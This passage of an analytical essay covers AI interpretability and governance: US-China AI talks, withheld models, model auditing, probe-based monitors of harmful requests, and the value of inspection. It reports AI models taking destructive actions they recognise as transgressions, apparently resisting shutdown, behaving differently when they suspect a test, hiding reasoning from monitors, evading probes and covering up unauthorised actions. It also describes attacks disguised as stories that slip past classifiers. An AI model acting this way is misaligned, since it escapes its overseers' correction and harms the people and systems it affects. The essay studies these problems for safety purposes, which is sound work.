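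Talks between the United States and China have moved more slowly. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

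In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before their release. This assumes that the models will be released.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. If two governments can't yet describe how they would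 check that a person is involved in a military decision, they are a long way from checking how a laboratory uses its own model.

Trust is also low. Just before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think these curbs will test the détente. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A player in the game who expects the other side to deploy would take the same view.

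In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests that September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He thinks dialogue can still help both governments understand the risks. If it convinced both of them that p was well above 0.1, mutual restraint would at least become possible. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both countries still need domestic systems that make companies report incidents before either can warn the other about them. A no-use agreement would also need systems that make companies report internal use. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December.

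### Two withheld models

Companies have sometimes held back models without an agreement. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026 to stop hackers from exploiting it. But it gave access to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and added 150 organisations in June (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also used the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which a no-use rule would have forbidden.

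This restraint gave defenders time, and it may have cost Anthropic fairly little because the partners were also customers. It did not stop competitors from building capable models. In the same year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra defeated AISI's hardened test network. This suggests a gap of months rather than years between Mythos Preview and its rivals, though the result is not a direct comparison and so can't show when a rival caught up.

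OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the model's planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The public did not get access, but OpenAI kept the parameters and could go on running the model. Before the end of the year, the company also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested. Outsiders cannot easily tell when rivals matched GPT-6.1 Astra, because they have no released version to compare with the rivals' models.

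Both companies held back one model for a specific reason and continued to develop others. Such restraint is much easier to sustain than a general promise not to deploy, because the company keeps its business and gives up only one product, while a study-only programme would have to give up all of them.

### How long a lead has to last

Suppose a study-only programme needs 18 months to get from a trained model to a finding that somebody puts to use. With a four-month lead, rivals would have an equally good model long before then, because the cycle is four and a half times as long as the lead. The table compares the same cycle with other estimates:

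| Situation | Time until the next rival catches up | Share of an 18-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| The best closed model against open-weight ones | About 3 months | 17% |
| An assumed lead | 4 months | 22% |
| The United States pauses alone | About 6 months | 33% |
| The United States and China pause, but nobody enforces this elsewhere | About 2 years | 133% |

The last two estimates are rough and come from Scher and colleagues. By these estimates, an agreement would have to include China to protect even one complete cycle, and protecting a second would also require enforcement in the rest of the world.

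But a rival that catches up still has to turn its model into something useful. The study-only programme gets there first if

programme's cycle < lead + rival's cycle

With an 18-month cycle and a four-month lead, the programme wins if the rival needs more than 14 months. A drug company that must run long trials may well need longer, while a software company may need only a week. An agreement could therefore cover only the uses where rivals move quickly, especially the use of models to build better models. This would restrict members less, but inspectors would find it even harder to tell permitted use from prohibited use.

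The parties also have to decide how the agreement ends. If it expires on a fixed date, every party will have powerful models ready to deploy that day, and each will have reason to start a little early. Releasing models one at a time, after people have inspected them and found no serious danger, would avoid that rush and give laboratories a commercial reason to become good at inspection.

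## Using insight from inspection alongside deployed models

A company doesn't need an agreement with its rivals to inspect a model before releasing it. It can sell the model's answers and still study the model wherever an explanation would add something to them. Anthropic and Google already do both, and they keep the income they would lose if they only studied their models.

Companies can inspect models to audit them before release, monitor them in service and correct what they learn in training. Scientists can use inspection to choose which of a model's predictions to test. Each of these jobs has an easier alternative, usually testing the model's behaviour or asking another model, and inspection is worth the extra effort only where it works better.

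### Auditing a model before release

Olah compared auditing to a mulligan, a second try at a golf shot, because developers who inspect a model and find that it has learned the wrong thing can discard it and train another. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes a game his team used to measure how well auditors do. One researcher altered a network, for instance to make it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another had to work out the change from the network's internals, without seeing its mistakes.

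Anthropic has played a similar game with a language model. Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes how one team gave a model a hidden fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, summarising a July 2025 interview with Nanda, goes further and says that the teams with sparse autoencoders won. But these teams knew there was a fault to find. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know this, and if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or they searched poorly.

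Inspection is now part of Anthropic's release process. For Claude Mythos Preview, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activity about two-thirds of the way through the model, then estimated which features contributed most to a given behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it recognised these actions as transgressions. Behaviour alone would not have shown this recognition, which matters because a developer would treat a model that misjudges what it is allowed to do differently from one that recognises a transgression and commits it anyway.

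Auditors can also change a model's internal activity and observe the effect. Models often recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal signs of this recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests. We can't tell from this experiment whether the ordinary tests made the model look safer than it is, or whether suspecting a test is part of how the model spots misuse, in which case that suspicion would also help with real users.

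Researchers often don't need to look inside a model to understand its behaviour. To check whether Claude models favour their own work, Anthropic told them that Claude had written a transcript and measured how much their ratings rose. Mythos Preview's ratings rose by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of the model's safety report. Reading a model's written reasoning can take just as little effort. When models appeared to resist being shut down in the middle of a set of maths problems, one of Nanda's colleagues read their reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems. According to Wiblin's summary, the resistance fell to zero once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing.

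Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning may be becoming less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditing a model's internals becomes more valuable as this easier method gets worse, even if the auditing tools don't improve.

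### Monitoring with probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build and use one, developers:

1. Label a collection of requests as harmful or harmless.
2. Run the requests through the model and save its activity at one layer.
3. Train the probe to tell the two groups apart from that activity.
4. Choose a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms.
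5. Score each new request, and block or check those above the threshold.

The simplest probe gives each part of the activity a weight and averages the result over the request:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here xᵢ is the activity at the i-th word and w is the list of weights. The calculation takes almost no extra compute, because the model already produces the activity while it processes the request.

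Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. They work at Google DeepMind, and Nanda is one of them. Averaging failed badly on long requests. If 50 words score 10 each and the other million score 0, the average is only 0.0005. The team's preferred probe instead scores every stretch of ten words or word fragments and keeps the highest result, so harmless text can't dilute the attack. They compared it with asking a Gemini model to judge each request:

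| Monitor | Harmless coding requests flagged | Attacks missed, short requests | Attacks missed, very long requests | Attacks missed, disguised as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Averaging probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |

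The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, the preferred probe was only slightly worse than Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse on disguised attacks. Using the probe but sending Flash the roughly 8% of requests where the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini.

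*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, aimed at requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The system used a fortieth of the computation needed to have a language model check everything. On real traffic it flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with 0.38% for an older version. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and no single method produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give.

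Both companies were testing their own products, and a determined attacker may have more than 1,700 hours. Accuracy also depends a lot on the test. Wiblin's summary gives an accuracy of 99.9% for earlier probe experiments on harmful requests, but Google's preferred probe missed more than 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it is weakest against whatever its developers didn't think to include.

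Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", calling them simple and boring. Developers learn from a probe that some pattern of activity accompanies harmful requests, but they can block those requests without finding out what the pattern represents. On the strict definition, acting on a probe's score is direct use. Probes therefore depend little on human understanding, though they have the best measured results of the complements to deployed models. This is also why they can monitor millions of conversations.

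### Correcting what a model learns

Training usually works by trial and error. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire wants to intervene during training instead, an approach it calls intentional design. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns from maths solutions written in pirate slang. The model gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. To see both lessons separately, researchers calculate how strongly a training step pushes on each feature:

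push on feature f = average over words of aₜ × (d · gₜ)

Here aₜ is the feature's strength at word t, d is its pattern, and gₜ is the gradient, which shows how changes in the model's activity at that word would affect the training error. A language model has already labelled the features, so someone who wants less pirate slang can find the relevant ones by their labels.

Simply blocking those features fails because the model finds another way to represent the slang. Goodfire says other algorithms can keep the maths and leave out the slang. A developer could get the same result without inspection by writing two versions of each solution and training the model to prefer the one without slang. Inspection should work better when nobody knows which unwanted lesson the data contains.

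In 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI learned how serious the problem was only from users after release. Goodfire thinks tools that compare a model's internals before and after training might have identified the specific problem the testers had sensed. That is plausible, but nobody ran the comparison at the time.

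Goodfire has also used a probe as a source of rewards, to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This could teach the model to evade the probe, so Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which processes the answers that the model in training produces. The model can't evade the probe by changing its internals alone, because the probe only reads those of the frozen copy. It can still learn to write false answers that the probe doesn't flag. Goodfire reports that the method removed hallucinations well and kept working over billions of words and word fragments of training. Surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations when researchers applied it to the newly trained model. These results are the company's own account, and it gives no figure for how much hallucination fell.

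Using inspection tools in training can make them less reliable for auditing, since a model that has learned to satisfy a tool may also pass an audit that uses it. Goodfire suggests training with fast tools and keeping slower, different ones for the final test. It concedes that this is untried, and that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent things. A model that evades one of them might therefore evade the others.

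### Choosing which predictions to test

Scientists often have far more predictions than they can afford to test. The cheap method is to test the highest-scoring ones. A team that also inspects the model can:

1. Find out which parts of the input each high score depends on.
2. Reject predictions that depend on a known fault in the data.
3. Group the rest by their apparent reason.
4. Test a few from each group, then return to the groups that succeed.

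Suppose a laboratory can test 50 molecules that a model has scored highly. 40% of the high-scoring molecules owe their scores to a fault in the data and never work, while 20% of the rest do. Testing by score alone yields about six successes. If inspecting the model lets the chemists remove the false leads first, they get ten. Without inspection, they would need about 33 more tests to find the extra four. At $20,000 a test, the inspection is worth up to about $670,000. At $50 a test, it would be worth less than $1,700, and the chemists should test more molecules instead.

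The project that found a new class of antibiotics comes closest to measuring what inspection adds, but its team relied on both the networks' scores and the explanations, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. A fairer trial would give half the tests to the highest-scoring compounds and half to compounds researchers chose after inspecting the networks, without telling the laboratory which were which.

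Using a second model to check the list would take less work than inspecting the first. The check might filter out molecules that are toxic or impossible to make. But it can't show whether the first model relied on chemistry or on the habits of one laboratory without access to the first model's internals.

### Amodei's race and Nanda's doubts

In 2019, Olah ranked auditing, deliberate design and feedback on a model's reasoning above microscopes, and later evidence supports this ranking. Auditing and monitoring are in routine use, while inspection has produced few new facts about the world. Olah hoped deliberate design would raise people's standards as well as improve products. He compared present methods to building bridges by piling up wood, and argued that once people have seen an engineer calculate whether a bridge will stand, they notice when that calculation is missing.

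Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He wants the equivalent of a medical scan that would reliably reveal a model's faults, including any tendency to deceive or seek power. In 2025 he bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, but he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

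To address the mismatch in dates, Amodei argues that restricting China's access to chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend part of it making interpretability work before going further. Olah's coalition would also have a strong lead, but it would use the time to learn about the world, whereas Amodei would use it to learn whether a model is safe to deploy.

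Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer whole models, but by July 2025 he saw no path to understanding them deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy very capable ones. He doesn't expect any other method to prove a model safe either, so he favours using several imperfect safeguards, each covering some of the others' gaps. Picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a useful safeguard, but it could not rule out deception, which might be in the part nobody understands.

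His team has since changed its work to match. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move towards tasks with measurable results and its rule of trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on models recognising that they are being tested, where adding or subtracting a pattern of activity worked better than more complex methods.

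Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had previously focused on fully understanding models but now focused more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He doesn't call the original aim impossible, but a funder should be wary of a plan that depends on complete understanding when teams at two leading companies have shifted away from it.

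A study-only programme can extract a useful fact from a model without understanding the model completely, as long as an independent test confirms the fact. Complete understanding matters more for Hubinger's first step, in which researchers verify that a model isn't optimising. If Nanda is right, nobody will be able to verify that with confidence, and the programme's safety will depend on keeping the model contained.

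### Whether the mixed strategy always wins

A company that deploys its models can also inspect them, so the mixed strategy yields the most output and income. But it gives up the safety that comes from not deploying. Lindsey notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Inspection can help people investigate such an incident, but by then the harm has happened.

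Whether that price is too high depends on the risk. Suppose deploying a model would earn a developer an extra $10 billion a year, and a disaster would cost the world $500 billion. Deployment does more harm than good once it raises the yearly chance of disaster by more than two percentage points. If inspection prevents a third of disasters, the developer can accept a model that would otherwise add up to three points. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, it can expect to profit from this mixed strategy until the remaining risk reaches 20 points, even when the expected harm to everyone else outweighs that profit.

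Commercial pressure may also change what people inspect. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations. Commercial use pays for the research, and a better tool for finding faults helps safety as well as sales. But a manager choosing between a probe that reduces complaints next month and a two-year search for an unknown biological mechanism will usually choose the probe. Goodfire intends to do both kinds of work, and its investors will presumably prefer whichever earns more.

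The two strategies can also apply to different models. A company might sell a model it considers safe enough and only study a more dangerous one. Revenue from the safer model would fund research on the other, which would solve the funding problem of a laboratory that only studies models. But the dangerous model would then be held by an organisation that knows how to deploy it and has customers waiting.

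### Speeding up AI itself

People who understand models better can build more capable ones, so interpretability might hasten the dangers it is meant to reduce. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports that Olah accepts that interpretability probably speeds up progress and that this is partly bad, but bets that the benefits are larger. Olah thinks the effect depends on whether people who understand their models can design better ones than an automated search can. If they can, progress speeds up, but the field also moves towards deliberate design, which should make models much easier to align with what people want. If they can't, the field gets neither the speedup nor the shift to deliberate design, but auditing remains useful.

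The argument works only if the good and bad effects occur together. A company could use inspection to make training cheaper while ignoring what it learns about safety. Goodfire hopes that intentional design will let models learn more from each example, which would help any developer, careful or not. Goodfire says it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence, but it can't control what others do with methods it publishes.

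A programme that studies models without deploying them would still face this problem. It would need better inspection tools than anyone else. Publishing those tools would help its rivals improve their models, but keeping them secret would slow the rest of the field's safety work.

### When to pay for an explanation

A buyer should try the cheap methods first and pay for inspection only if they fall short. They are most likely to fall short when experiments are expensive, decisions are regulated, or failures are rare but severe.

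Inspecting a model before running an experiment is worthwhile if it costs less than the trials it would save. A company about to spend $100 million on a drug trial can reasonably spend $1 million finding out whether the model's prediction comes from a fault in the data. It should spend little on inspection if an inexpensive animal study would reveal the same problem.

The law requires a reason for some decisions. Amodei's example is mortgage assessments, where lenders can't use a model that nobody can explain. Asking the model for its reason isn't enough, because it may describe a method it didn't use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with addition. Current inspection methods may not be enough either, because a lender needs a correct reason for every applicant it rejects, and circuit tracing often fails to find one. A simpler model with rules that staff can read is usually the better choice, unless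 it makes many more mistakes.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing behaviour. If a failure occurs with probability q on each request, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model fails once in a million requests, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding the failure, and a 95% chance would take about three million tests. A service that handles a billion requests a month would have about 1,000 such failures in that time. Inspection can help if the failure has a recognisable cause inside the model, because researchers can look for the cause directly or activate it deliberately. If nobody knows what to look for, researchers have no examples to train a probe on, and an audit may miss the fault too. When such a failure could be catastrophic, it is safer to limit what the model can do, or not to deploy it.
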